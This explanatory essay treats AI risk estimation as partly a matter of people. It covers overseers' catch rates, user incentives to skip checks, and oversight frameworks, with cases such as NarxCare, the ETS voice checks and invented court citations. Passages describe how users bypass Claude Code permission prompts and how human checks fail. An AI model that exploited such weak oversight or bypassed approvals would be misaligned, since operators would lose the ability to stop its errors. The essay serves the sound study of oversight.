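# User incentives and human oversight in AI risk estimates

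## What a risk estimate is and where people enter it

A risk estimate for an AI system is a statement of what can go wrong when people use it, how likely that is and how bad it would be. The technical part is how often the system makes a harmful error on a given kind of task. The rest depends on people. Users, who give the system work or act on its output, decide how often to rely on it and for what, and they respond to what their employers, customers and laws reward or punish. An overseer, whose job is to check the system and who can stop or correct it, catches only some errors. The user and the overseer are often the same person. The operator, the organisation that runs the system in its own work, decides how much time, training and authority the overseer gets. Courts and regulators can stop a failure quickly or let it continue for years.

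A model's accuracy in laboratory tests leaves all of this out. Two organisations can install the same model and end up with very different amounts of harm, but an estimate based only on the model's error rate would be the same for both.

### Kaplan and Garrick's three questions

Engineers made some of the first detailed quantitative risk analyses for nuclear power plants in the 1970s, and a definition that analysts still cite dates from shortly afterwards. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer fills one row of a table, with a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole table:

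R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The analyst sorts the rows by damage and adds up the probabilities, starting from the worst row. Each running total is the chance of a loss at least as large as the one in that row. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of these totals a risk curve. They also add a final row for "other" scenarios, the ones nobody has thought of, so that the analyst has to assign them a probability and defend it.

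The common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence can make very different risks look equal. A system that causes a hundred losses of £100 every year has the same expected annual loss, £10,000, as one with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a single £10 million loss. But an operator that could not survive a £10 million loss has good reason to treat the two systems differently. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, similarly argues that for risk-averse decision-makers, the average gives too little weight to the extremes they care about most.

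Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish hazard from risk, which matters even more for AI. A hazard is a source of danger, while risk includes the likelihood that the source causes damage. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is very risky in a rowboat but not in a liner. They express this symbolically as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, and they count simple awareness as a safeguard because a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger from it.

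An AI failure is more like a hazard than a harm. When a model misreads a scan, nobody has been harmed yet. Harm follows if a doctor accepts the reading and treats the patient accordingly, and no one reverses the decision in time. Each of these steps has its own probability, and most of those probabilities depend on what people do.

A risk estimate also depends on what the estimator knows. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox without knowing it was there. He would have said that reaching inside was perfectly safe, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. A developer (the company that builds the model) is in much the same position when it estimates the risk at a hospital whose checking it has never observed.

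Analysts often have no data on how people will behave around a system, and are then tempted to leave the human terms out of the estimate. Kaplan and Garrick's distinction between frequency and probability helps here. A frequency is measured over repeated trials, such as the share of planted errors that a hospital ward's staff caught last month. A probability expresses a state of knowledge as a number, so analysts can also give one for a ward that hasn't switched the system on yet. Kaplan and Garrick argue that when data are scarce, analysts have only probability to work with. Leaving out the human terms doesn't avoid a judgement about them. An analyst who counts every model error as a harm has assumed that overseers catch nothing, and one who writes only that "a human reviews all outputs" has assumed that they catch everything.

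### The basic formula

For a single scenario, the inputs combine by multiplication:

expected harm = uses × failure rate × (1 − catch rate) × loss per uncaught failure

Uses are the number of times people run the system on the relevant task over some period. They are the countable part of exposure, which is how often and on which tasks people use a system in a way that could cause harm. The failure rate is the share of uses in which the system produces a harmful error or action. The catch rate is the share of those failures that a check stops, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't stop. The loss can be measured in any unit that suits the case, such as injuries, money or days of wrongful detention. Because the result is an average, with the weakness just described, the analyst should calculate it for each scenario and keep the results separate.

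Suppose two hospitals use the same model, which makes a harmful error in 2% of cases. Staff catch 90% of the errors at the first hospital and 40% at the second. Harmful errors therefore go uncaught in 0.2% of cases at the first (0.02 × 0.10) and 1.2% at the second (0.02 × 0.60). Over 10,000 cases, that is 20 patients at the first and 120 at the second, a sixfold difference due entirely to how many errors staff catch. To match the first hospital by changing only the model, the second would need one with an error rate of about 0.33%.

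Harm is proportional to the miss rate, so a five-point gain in the catch rate removes a larger share of the harm when the catch rate is already high. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% halves the harm, while raising it from 40% to 45% removes only about 8%. Overconfidence also leads to a larger proportional underestimate of harm when the catch rate is high. An operator that believes its staff catch 99% of errors, when they actually catch 95%, has underestimated its harm by a factor of five.

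Different people can move different terms.

| Term | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Users, operators, public institutions | Users choose which tasks to hand over, operators choose where to install the system, and a regulator can forbid a use |
| Failure rate | Developers, operators, users | Developers improve the model; operators and users can raise the rate by giving it work it handles badly |
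| Catch rate | Overseers, operators, public institutions | Overseers read closely or skim; operators set workload and training; laws can make it easy or dangerous to overrule the system |
| Loss per uncaught failure | Developers, operators, public institutions | Developers limit what the model is able to do; appeals, monitoring and a fast shutdown limit how far an error spreads |

Users are missing from the last row because they often don't bear the loss. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most of them harmed people who had not interacted with the system directly. An estimate that counts only harm to users will therefore be too low, and a user deciding how carefully to check an output may have little personal reason to consider harm to others.

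The terms also affect one another. A more accurate model may attract more uses and lead its overseers to check it less carefully, so it is unsafe to assume that the other three terms stay the same when one improves.

### What incident records show

Records of actual harm provide evidence that the human terms matter in practice. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 reported harms and near misses. It traced the chain of events between the use of an AI system and the harm, and found six mechanisms.

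Three of the mechanisms involve intent. Harm by design covers systems built to do damage, such as apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. In misuse, a user puts an ordinary system to a harmful purpose its developer did not intend. Attacks on AI systems are cyberattacks, including prompts users write to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The unintentional mechanisms are AI failures (errors, malfunctions and biased outputs), failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where an organisation deploys it.

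Hoffmann derived the six mechanisms from an earlier, non-random review of more than 200 incidents, then tested them on a random sample of 200. AI failure was by far the most common, with 89 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders rarely know which model was behind an incident. The database depends on journalism, so these proportions partly reflect which incidents reporters covered.

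The 89 reflects human oversight as well as technical failure, because Hoffmann allows an incident to count under several mechanisms, and any AI failure that hurt someone also got past whatever check was in place. In one of the study's examples of AI failure, Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for disabled people under a Medicaid programme. Errors in how it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy produced wrong calculations for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. In the formula's terms, the failure rate was high and the operator's catch rate was close to zero, so the loss kept growing until the lawsuit.

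The checks failed for quite different reasons in the cases that Hoffmann files under human oversight. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to detect cheating in an English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom could take for their visas. Over three years, the software marked 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, but reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests and called the rest questionable. The government then cancelled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann thinks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, likely played a part. This is an inference, since it is unclear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices, but a flag rate of 97% should have alarmed anyone who saw it.

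Incentives mattered more with NarxCare, a tool that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Its maker presents the score as information that prescribers are free to disagree with. But many states require prescribers to consult the program, and in some states police can see the data without a warrant and use it to prosecute them. Doctors who feared for their licences relied heavily on the scores, and patients in real pain went without medication. These doctors may have noticed when a score was wrong, but only overruling it put them at personal risk. A test of whether doctors can spot bad scores would therefore have overestimated how many they would correct in practice.

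Overseers can also fail because they have too little time. US investigators of crashes involving driver-assistance systems found many in which the car returned control to the driver less than one second before impact, which is too late for even skilled and motivated drivers to achieve a useful catch rate.

The formula as it stands leaves out integration harm. After Chicago's police installed ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire, an evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier level, and that officers became slower to reach people who had called 911. This could happen even if the detector made no mistakes. An analyst who multiplies by a failure rate will get zero for such a case, so it needs its own row in Kaplan and Garrick's table, with a probability and a loss but no error.

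Hoffmann's broadest claim is that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. Hoffmann supports this with cases in which narrow, single-purpose systems did serious damage. These cases show that a system need not be powerful to be harmful, but they don't measure a correlation. The database doesn't record how often systems were used, so older and simpler systems may appear often because organisations had used them more widely and for longer. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* concedes that the pattern may change as large general-purpose models spread through the economy and public administration.

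### Whether safety belongs to the model

An analysis that treats people, organisations and technology as one working system is usually called "sociotechnical". Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* traces the term to the Tavistock Institute, a research and consulting body founded by British social scientists after the Second World War. Its researchers studied a coal mine where large new machines should have raised output per worker, but labour slowdowns were cancelling the gains. The miners had worked in small, stable teams paid by weight, which gave them quick feedback and a reason to compete. The machines needed many men at once, and the new measure of productivity combined everyone's output. The researchers concluded that the machinery and the miners' social life had to be understood together. Chen and Metcalf regard this kind of analysis as a complement to technical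 testing, which remains necessary.

Some writers deny that safety is a property of a model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, compare trying to make a model that no one can misuse to trying to make a computer that no one can use for bad things. A model asked for a polite email about an unpaid invoice lacks the context to distinguish an accountant from a fraudster. A safeguard strict enough to stop the fraudster will probably stop other emails too, as Hoffmann notes of phishing in general. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) similarly criticizes the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks, for defining safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs.

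An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that making each component less hazardous may not reduce harm. It gives the example of New Orleans, where attention to the broken levee after Hurricane Katrina led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system. But depleted public services and other decaying infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) raises a more awkward objection to risk estimates. It draws on a tradition of system safety that aims to eliminate loss in every state of the system that designers can foresee, whereas the formula above serves only the goal of keeping the probability of loss below a tolerable level. The objection is a fair warning against treating a low risk estimate as permission to proceed. But it doesn't help an operator choose between two imperfect arrangements, which requires comparing how much harm each would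 let through.

Cullen (2024) has a good reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, list "total inability to cause a catastrophe" among the arguments a developer could offer for its system. If a model cannot cause a catastrophe, careless overseers and badly paid users cannot make it cause one. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call work on the model apart from any particular application "upstream" and work on the system in its context of use "downstream".

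The formula is consistent with both positions, because a product is zero when any of its factors is zero. Proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability rules out a whole scenario, whatever the people around it do. Without such proof, a model's ability limits how bad a single failure can be but is a poor guide to how many failures get through. The Arkansas algorithm, for example, was a simple one. As models become more capable and operators give them more authority, the loss per uncaught failure is likely to rise. A miss rate that was tolerable for a system that drafts letters may be far too high for one that sends payments.

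## Mapping who uses the system, who checks it and what each is rewarded for

An analyst can't estimate a catch rate without knowing who has the job of catching errors, and what happens to them when they do. The first step is therefore to map the people around the system:

1. Name the harmful outcome by saying what happens to whom. "The risk score is wrong" is only a model error. "A patient in severe pain goes without medication because the score overstated her risk" is a harm that particular people can cause or prevent.
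2. List everyone who could cause that outcome or stop it, including people who never use the system, such as members of a licensing board.
3. For each of them, record what they see, what they can do, how long they have, and what they gain or lose by acting.

The map should show what each person gains or loses by taking the specific action that would stop the harm. Doctors generally want to help their patients, but the map has to show what happens to a doctor who overrules the score.

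Official documents are a reasonable place to start, though they can leave out a lot. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola in one Dutch city, where the tool applies welfare law to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. The city's public register of algorithms described the tool's data, the caseworkers' discretion and the complaints procedure. The researchers then asked eight people from the municipality, civil society groups and the ombudsmen's offices (which mediate disputes between citizens and the city) to help map the system. Their contributions revealed hazards that the register did not, including that people might be unable to contest a wrongful decision despite the complaints procedure. Eight people discussing one tool can't show how common such gaps are, and the researchers didn't recruit the tool's developers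 or the citizens it assessed. An operator drawing its own map should talk to both groups, and to the staff who use the tool every day, because they know how long a check really takes.

### Where the overseer stands

An overseer can approve each decision before it takes effect, watch a running system and intervene, or review its results in aggregate. The first two are usually called "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, also discuss "human in command", where people keep ultimate authority over the system. Even then, an analyst needs to know when and how those people check the system's work.

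Someone who approves each decision can stop an error before it hurts anyone, provided the case contains evidence of the error. A radiologist, for example, can compare the software's finding with the scan. But an approver who sees one case at a time will miss patterns. In the ETS voice-recognition case, only someone who counted the flags could see the 97% flag rate, and Hoffmann concludes that nobody did such a review on a large scale. Approval also takes time, which may be unacceptable in an emergency.

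Monitoring suits systems that act too quickly or too often for anyone to approve every action. A monitor can interrupt a failure that is visible and develops slowly, but will miss errors that look normal or are over within a second. People are also bad at watching passively for long periods. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend monitoring for low-risk systems, but a high-risk system may also act too quickly for a person to approve each action. A driver can't approve every steering movement of a partly automated car, so has to monitor it instead, even though a mistake can be fatal. The analyst shouldn't assume a high catch rate just because the stakes are high.

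Reviewing results in aggregate can reveal that a model is getting worse over time or treats two groups differently. The reviewer can then have it retrained or withdrawn, but too late to help the people it has already harmed. Rare, severe errors may barely change an average. The reviewer also depends on what the organisation records. For example, a bank that follows up only the loans it granted can't tell which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

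### What an overseer needs

Putting someone in the right position doesn't guarantee that they can do the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can change what the system does, or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives them only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores their objections by default.
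- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- Self-control: they can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must correct unfair rankings while also inviting only the "best" candidates has a conflict between the two roles.

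Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and what counts as enough depends on the setting. They derive the conditions by argument and don't measure how much each one matters. But the conditions help to break the catch rate into parts that an analyst can estimate:

catch rate = P(notices the error) × P(acts, having noticed) × P(the action works, having acted)

Epistemic access mainly affects how many errors overseers notice, intentions affect how many of those they act on, and causal power affects how often they succeed. A lack of self-control can lower either of the first two. Suppose overseers notice 80% of errors, act on 25% of those, and succeed 90% of the time when they act. The catch rate is then 18%. Training them to notice every error would raise it to only 22.5%, while getting them to act twice as often would raise it to 36%. An operator that doesn't know which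 of the three rates is low may well spend its money on the wrong one.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a later framework that involved two of the same researchers, turns these conditions into questions for an organisation. It separates the "task layer", where people do the work with the AI system, from the "oversight layer", where people monitor that work and intervene. One person can have a role in both. The framework divides oversight into real-time checks on individual outputs, systemic checks on performance over many cases, and compliance checks that enforce rules and contracts. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects a particular report while a clinical safety officer looks for trends across reports.

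Using the framework also requires more detail about why an overseer might fail. To monitor well, overseers must have the right information available, detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and a feasible action. Gaube and colleagues count financial losses and reputational damage as part of feasibility, which is useful because an overseer may have fitting intentions but be afraid to act. Sterz and colleagues discuss such pressures, noting for example that having to file a report after every override may discourage people from overriding, but none of their four conditions deals specifically with these pressures.

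Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what revealed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. The researchers didn't test whether overseers caught more errors after the template was filled in.

### Controllers, actions and feedback

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, shows how the people in a system affect one another, which a list of them doesn't. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. Each controller, whether a person, an organisation or software, acts on the process below it and receives feedback about the results.

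*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) summarises the method in four steps. The analyst identifies the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and works out why someone might take each one. Leveson and John Thomas's 2018 handbook lists four ways for an action to be unsafe. With opioids, for example, a doctor might fail to prescribe a drug the patient needs, prescribe one that is dangerous for her, prescribe the right one too late, or stop a long-term prescription too soon.

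The method is good at exposing missing controllers. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied a related technique to a generic company they assembled from the published safety frameworks of leading AI developers. They found a controller with authority to expand the use of a model inside the company, but none with authority to reduce it. The documents also described pausing or restricting a model without naming anyone to do it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have such people internally, but an outside analyst has no grounds for giving that check a high catch rate.

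Carlucci and colleagues also warn that different analysts would plausibly draw different maps from the same sources, so it makes sense for two people to draw the map separately and compare results. STPA assigns no probabilities, but analysts can enter each scenario they find with it as a row in Kaplan and Garrick's table.

### NarxCare as a worked map

NarxCare, the American opioid risk tool from the previous section, has a one-sided penalty that a simple description of its oversight would leave out. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) describes it as a set of tools to help clinicians analyse data from prescription drug monitoring programmes, the government-run databases of controlled drugs. One of its scores, the Overdose Risk Score, runs from 0 to 999. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that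 the company markets this score as only for "raising awareness", while its user guides recommend specific actions for different score ranges.

In the harm named earlier, a patient goes without medication because the score overstated her risk. Her treatment is the process at the bottom of the map. The doctor controls it by prescribing or refusing to, and the pharmacist controls it by filling the prescription or declining to. Both receive the score, which Bamboo Health controls, as feedback. Licensing boards and police are above them on the map. They can punish prescribers, and their feedback is the prescription record.

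| Who | What they see | What they can do | How long they have | What they gain or lose by correcting an overstated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The score, the prescription history and the patient | Prescribe despite the score | One appointment | Helps the patient, but risks an investigation and their licence |
| Pharmacist | The score and the prescription | Fill the prescription | The wait at the counter | Helps the patient, but takes on a similar risk |
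| Patient | Her own pain | Complain or find another doctor | Until her medication runs out | Gets treatment, but may look like a drug-seeker |
| Licensing boards and police | Prescription records | Investigate and punish, or hold back | No fixed limit | No obvious reward for finding untreated pain |
| Bamboo Health | Prescription data | Change the score or its guidance | No fixed limit | Little outside pressure to look for this harm |

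The time limits and the last two rewards are inferences, which a real analyst would check by interviewing the people concerned.

The doctor's entry combines two separate pressures, the duty to consult the monitoring programme and the fear of appearing to over-prescribe. According to a 2021 *Wired* investigation by Maia Szalavitz, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, doctors and pharmacists in most states can lose their licences for neglecting the duty. But a doctor can fulfil it by opening the page, whatever they then prescribe, so abolishing the duty might not remove the fear. There is some official pressure in the other direction, though it comes from an agency that can't take away a doctor's licence. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health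 agency, warned clinicians against using the data in ways that harm patients.

The penalty makes doctors much more likely to correct some errors than others. A doctor who thinks a score is too low can refuse the drug at little personal risk, but one who thinks it is too high has to prescribe against it and risk the penalty. A map that listed only "doctor reviews score" would leave out this difference and imply a single catch rate. The analyst needs a separate rate for each direction of error, because an average could make the oversight look adequate while patients in pain got almost no protection.

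The simple map would also leave out the pharmacist. When a score overstates a patient's risk, she gets her medication only if both the doctor and the pharmacist are willing to go against the score, because either can refuse. If doctors prescribe despite 40% of overstated scores, and pharmacists fill 80% of those prescriptions, the combined catch rate is 32%, lower than the 40% for doctors alone. When a score is too low, however, the pharmacist offers a second chance to stop a dangerous prescription.

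It also wouldn't show how little the doctor can know about the score's reliability. In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the model from its published inputs, which include the dose and the number of prescribers and pharmacies. Between 1% and 32% of the patients their versions flagged had the outcome in question, compared with the 75% the company reports. This doesn't prove the company's figure wrong, because the company trained its model on overdose deaths, while Wang and colleagues had to use addiction treatment and diagnosis codes. But if researchers with millions of records can't tell why the results differ, a doctor with one patient has little chance of judging how far to trust the score.

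The most serious omission is feedback. Monitoring programmes record the drugs that pharmacies dispense, so they have no record of a prescription that a doctor never wrote. An official looking at the totals cannot distinguish a patient who no longer needs opioids from one who has lost a drug she needs. If the second patient finds another doctor who will prescribe, that can raise her score, because the number of prescribers is one of its inputs. Following up patients after a refusal could reveal this harm, but McElfresh and colleagues found that the public studies of the score had tested only how well it predicts, and that nobody had evaluated its effect on patients.

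The Veterans Health Administration, which provides medical care to former members of the US military, gives its reviewers a more definite job. It has its own opioid risk score, STORM, which comes with suggested ways to reduce each patient's risk. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* describes a 2018 policy that required medical centres to review the cases of patients in the top 1% of scores. Half the centres, chosen at random, also received notice that completing too few reviews would bring additional support and oversight. This gave those centres an incentive to complete the reviews, but counting reviews doesn't show whether they were any good, and a centre could meet its target by rushing them.

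### Signs of a bad map

An analyst can spot some faults in oversight before estimating any numbers. The overseer may have too little time. A reviewer who has to check 400 outputs in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and the analyst should ask whether anyone could find the relevant error that quickly. The overseer may also lack authority, able to report a problem but having to wait for someone else to stop the system. The map should then include that person and the delay.

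A check that no one is paid to do is harder to spot, because policies often describe it as "staff will monitor outputs". The analyst should ask whose job description includes the check, how many hours they have for it, and what other work they would have to put off. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, in which case people who check carefully are at a disadvantage even if their employer officially requires the checks. If nobody can name the person who does a check, the analyst should set its catch rate to zero until someone produces evidence that it happens.

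## Estimating how incentives change what users do

After mapping what each person around a system gains or loses, the analyst has to turn those gains and losses into numbers. For users, incentives change three inputs to the estimate: how often they use the system, which tasks they give it, and whether they check its output.

People use a system more when using it becomes less tedious. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, can have an automated checker approve its actions instead of asking the user. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who adopted this mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). These customers chose the mode, so they may have been busier already. Even so, an operator that removes an approval step should expect uses to rise, and harm rises in proportion if the other terms in the risk estimate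 stay the same.

The tasks users choose to give a model affect its failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of routine tasks and 2% of difficult ones. If 10% of the tasks users give it are difficult, the overall failure rate is 0.29%. If deadlines lead users to delegate more difficult tasks, raising that share to 40%, the rate rises to 0.86% with no change in the model. Delegating difficult tasks often saves users the most time, so this shift is likely wherever pay or promotion depends on output. The analyst should measure the failure rate on a sample of the tasks users submit, and measure it again after a change in targets or deadlines.

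### The checking rule

A check costs the user time on every use. It pays off only when the output contains a failure, the check stops it, and the user would otherwise have suffered a loss. A user who weighs costs will therefore check only if:

failure rate × chance the check works × loss borne by the user > cost of checking

The chance that a check works is the share of failures it stops when the user carries it out. The catch rate is the share it stops out of all failures, including those in outputs that nobody checks. If users check half of all outputs and a check works 80% of the time, the catch rate is 40%.

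Dividing both sides by the second and third terms gives the failure rate at which checking stops being worthwhile:

threshold = cost of checking ÷ (chance the check works × loss borne by the user)

Suppose a check takes $0.50 of the user's time and stops 80% of failures, and each failure that gets through costs the user $500. The user is then better off not checking if the failure rate is below 0.50 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 0.125%. But suppose each failure does $20,000 of damage in total, most of it to other people. If the user had to bear all of it, the threshold would be about 0.003%. Between those two rates, the user saves money by skipping checks that would prevent more damage than they cost. At a failure rate of 0.1%, for example, each 50-cent check prevents an average of $16 of damage, but only 40 cents of that would have fallen on the user.

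The user's loss is usually uncertain, because other people may never discover the failure or trace it to the user. A $5,000 penalty with a 10% chance of discovery is an expected loss of $500. The loss can also depend on the direction of the error, as it did for doctors using NarxCare. In that case, the analyst should apply the rule to each direction separately.

### How a better model can do more harm

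Suppose a new version of the model halves the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the other values stay the same. With the old version, a check costs 50 cents and saves the user 80 cents on average, so the user checks, and a fifth of the failures get through, or 0.04% of uses. With the new version, a check saves only 40 cents, so the user stops checking and every failure gets through. The uncaught rate rises to 0.1%, so the better model does two and a half times as much harm. Without checks, its failure rate would have to fall below 0.04% for it to do less harm than the old version did with checks.

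Real users wouldn't all stop checking at the same point, because some are busier than others. If the cost of a check is spread evenly across users from $0 to $1, 80% check the old version and 40% the new one.

| Assumption | Uncaught failures with the old model | Uncaught failures with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate stays at 80% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Every check costs $0.50 | 0.04% | 0.1% |
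| Cost varies from $0 to $1 | 0.072% | 0.068% |

When the cost of checking varies across users, halving the failure rate reduces harm by only about 6%. This is more plausible than a complete reversal, but far less than the 50% reduction an analyst would predict if they assumed the catch rate stayed the same. The operator could keep more of the benefit by making checks cheaper. If every user faced the same cost, a check that took 30 cents' worth of the user's time would still be worthwhile at a failure rate of 0.1%, and only 0.02% of uses would end in an uncaught failure.

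### How far people follow the rule

The rule assumes that effort and rewards affect whether people check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They measured overreliance, or how often people accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong.

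In one experiment, 114 participants each earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other half. They relied less on the AI's wrong answers when the reward was higher. Other experiments varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answer. Highlighting the AI's proposed route on the maze reduced overreliance in hard mazes but not in easy ones, where people could solve the maze themselves about as quickly as they could check the route. In a small exploratory test, 15 people saw a version that marked in blue every place where the route went through a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer.

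In the experiment that tested both, the highlighted route had a larger estimated effect than the higher reward (2.47 against 0.93 in the researchers' statistical models). So an operator with a limited budget might do better to make errors easier to see than to pay people more for finding them. But fifty cents is a small reward, and a professional who could lose a job might respond more strongly.

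These results support the direction of the rule, but they can't confirm its threshold. A real system's failure rate may be far below 1%, and users can't learn a rate that low from experience. If a model fails in 0.2% of uses, about 55% of people will have had no failures after 300 uses. People who rarely check will notice even fewer of the failures they do have. Users may sensibly conclude that the system is safe and stop checking, even though they would still benefit from checking at the true failure rate in the example above. The analyst should therefore apply the rule using the failure rate that users believe, which can be estimated from interviews or a survey.

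Some people also fail to act when they have strong reason to. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the *Financial Times*, mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. Steering away takes almost no effort and a crash can seriously harm the driver, so weighing effort against harm doesn't explain this well. Perhaps they trusted the car too much, or assumed that the experimenters would keep them safe. Professional pride, in contrast, may keep people checking even when they gain little from it. The rule is most useful for predicting whether people will check more or less when an incentive changes, but how much they check has to be measured.

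### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Users' Claude Code settings provide evidence from ordinary work. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before running commands on the user's computer. Users can write rules that approve some commands in advance, or turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, which can change or delete files. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, through which the assistant can do almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed.

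The checking rule predicts roughly this. Each prompt interrupts the user, most commands are safe, and a developer may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Users scrutinize plans much more, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans arrive less often, and a bad one wastes the user's own time, so reading a plan is more likely to be worth the effort.

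The two rejection rates don't show how many errors users catch. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and if 97% of commands are safe, a careful user will approve 97% of them. To distinguish careful approval from habitual approval, researchers have to plant dangerous commands, as Anthropic did in a test with 1,053 paid testers. The company also published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its automated checker as the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly.

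The settings limit the catch rate. Suppose users stop 60% of the dangerous commands they are prompted about. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts, and dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, the overall catch rate is at most 45%. Rules that approve commands in advance lower it further. An operator can usually read these settings directly, and should check them before assuming that its staff see every request.

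### Invented citations in court

A language model can produce a convincing reference to a court case that doesn't exist. A lawyer can look up the case in a few minutes, which nearly always settles whether it exists. Hallucinations are also common. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools, even though these tools retrieve documents before answering.

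Suppose looking up a citation costs $20 of a lawyer's time and catches 95% of errors, and 17% of citations contain an error. Checking is then worthwhile if each uncaught error costs the lawyer more than about $124 on average. If the only cost is a $3,000 penalty, the chance that an uncaught error leads to the penalty must be above about 4%. A lawyer who thinks the chance is lower has no financial reason to check, even if an error could harm the client.

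The *Flycatcher* trademark case in New York shows that the gains and losses can fall on different people. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one of the defence lawyer's briefs did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. At ten minutes each, checking them all would have taken ten hours. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Skipping the checks saved the lawyer time, but it lost his client the case and made the opposing side and the court spend time on the false citations.

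Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions that deal with invented content. An early and well-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York court dealt with ten invented cases in June 2023. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* counted 129 cases in the database around May 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 that December. The total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases later that month.

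Vaquill also counted the American entries that involved a lawyer: 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The count rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025, and at the pace so far it would slightly more than double in 2026.

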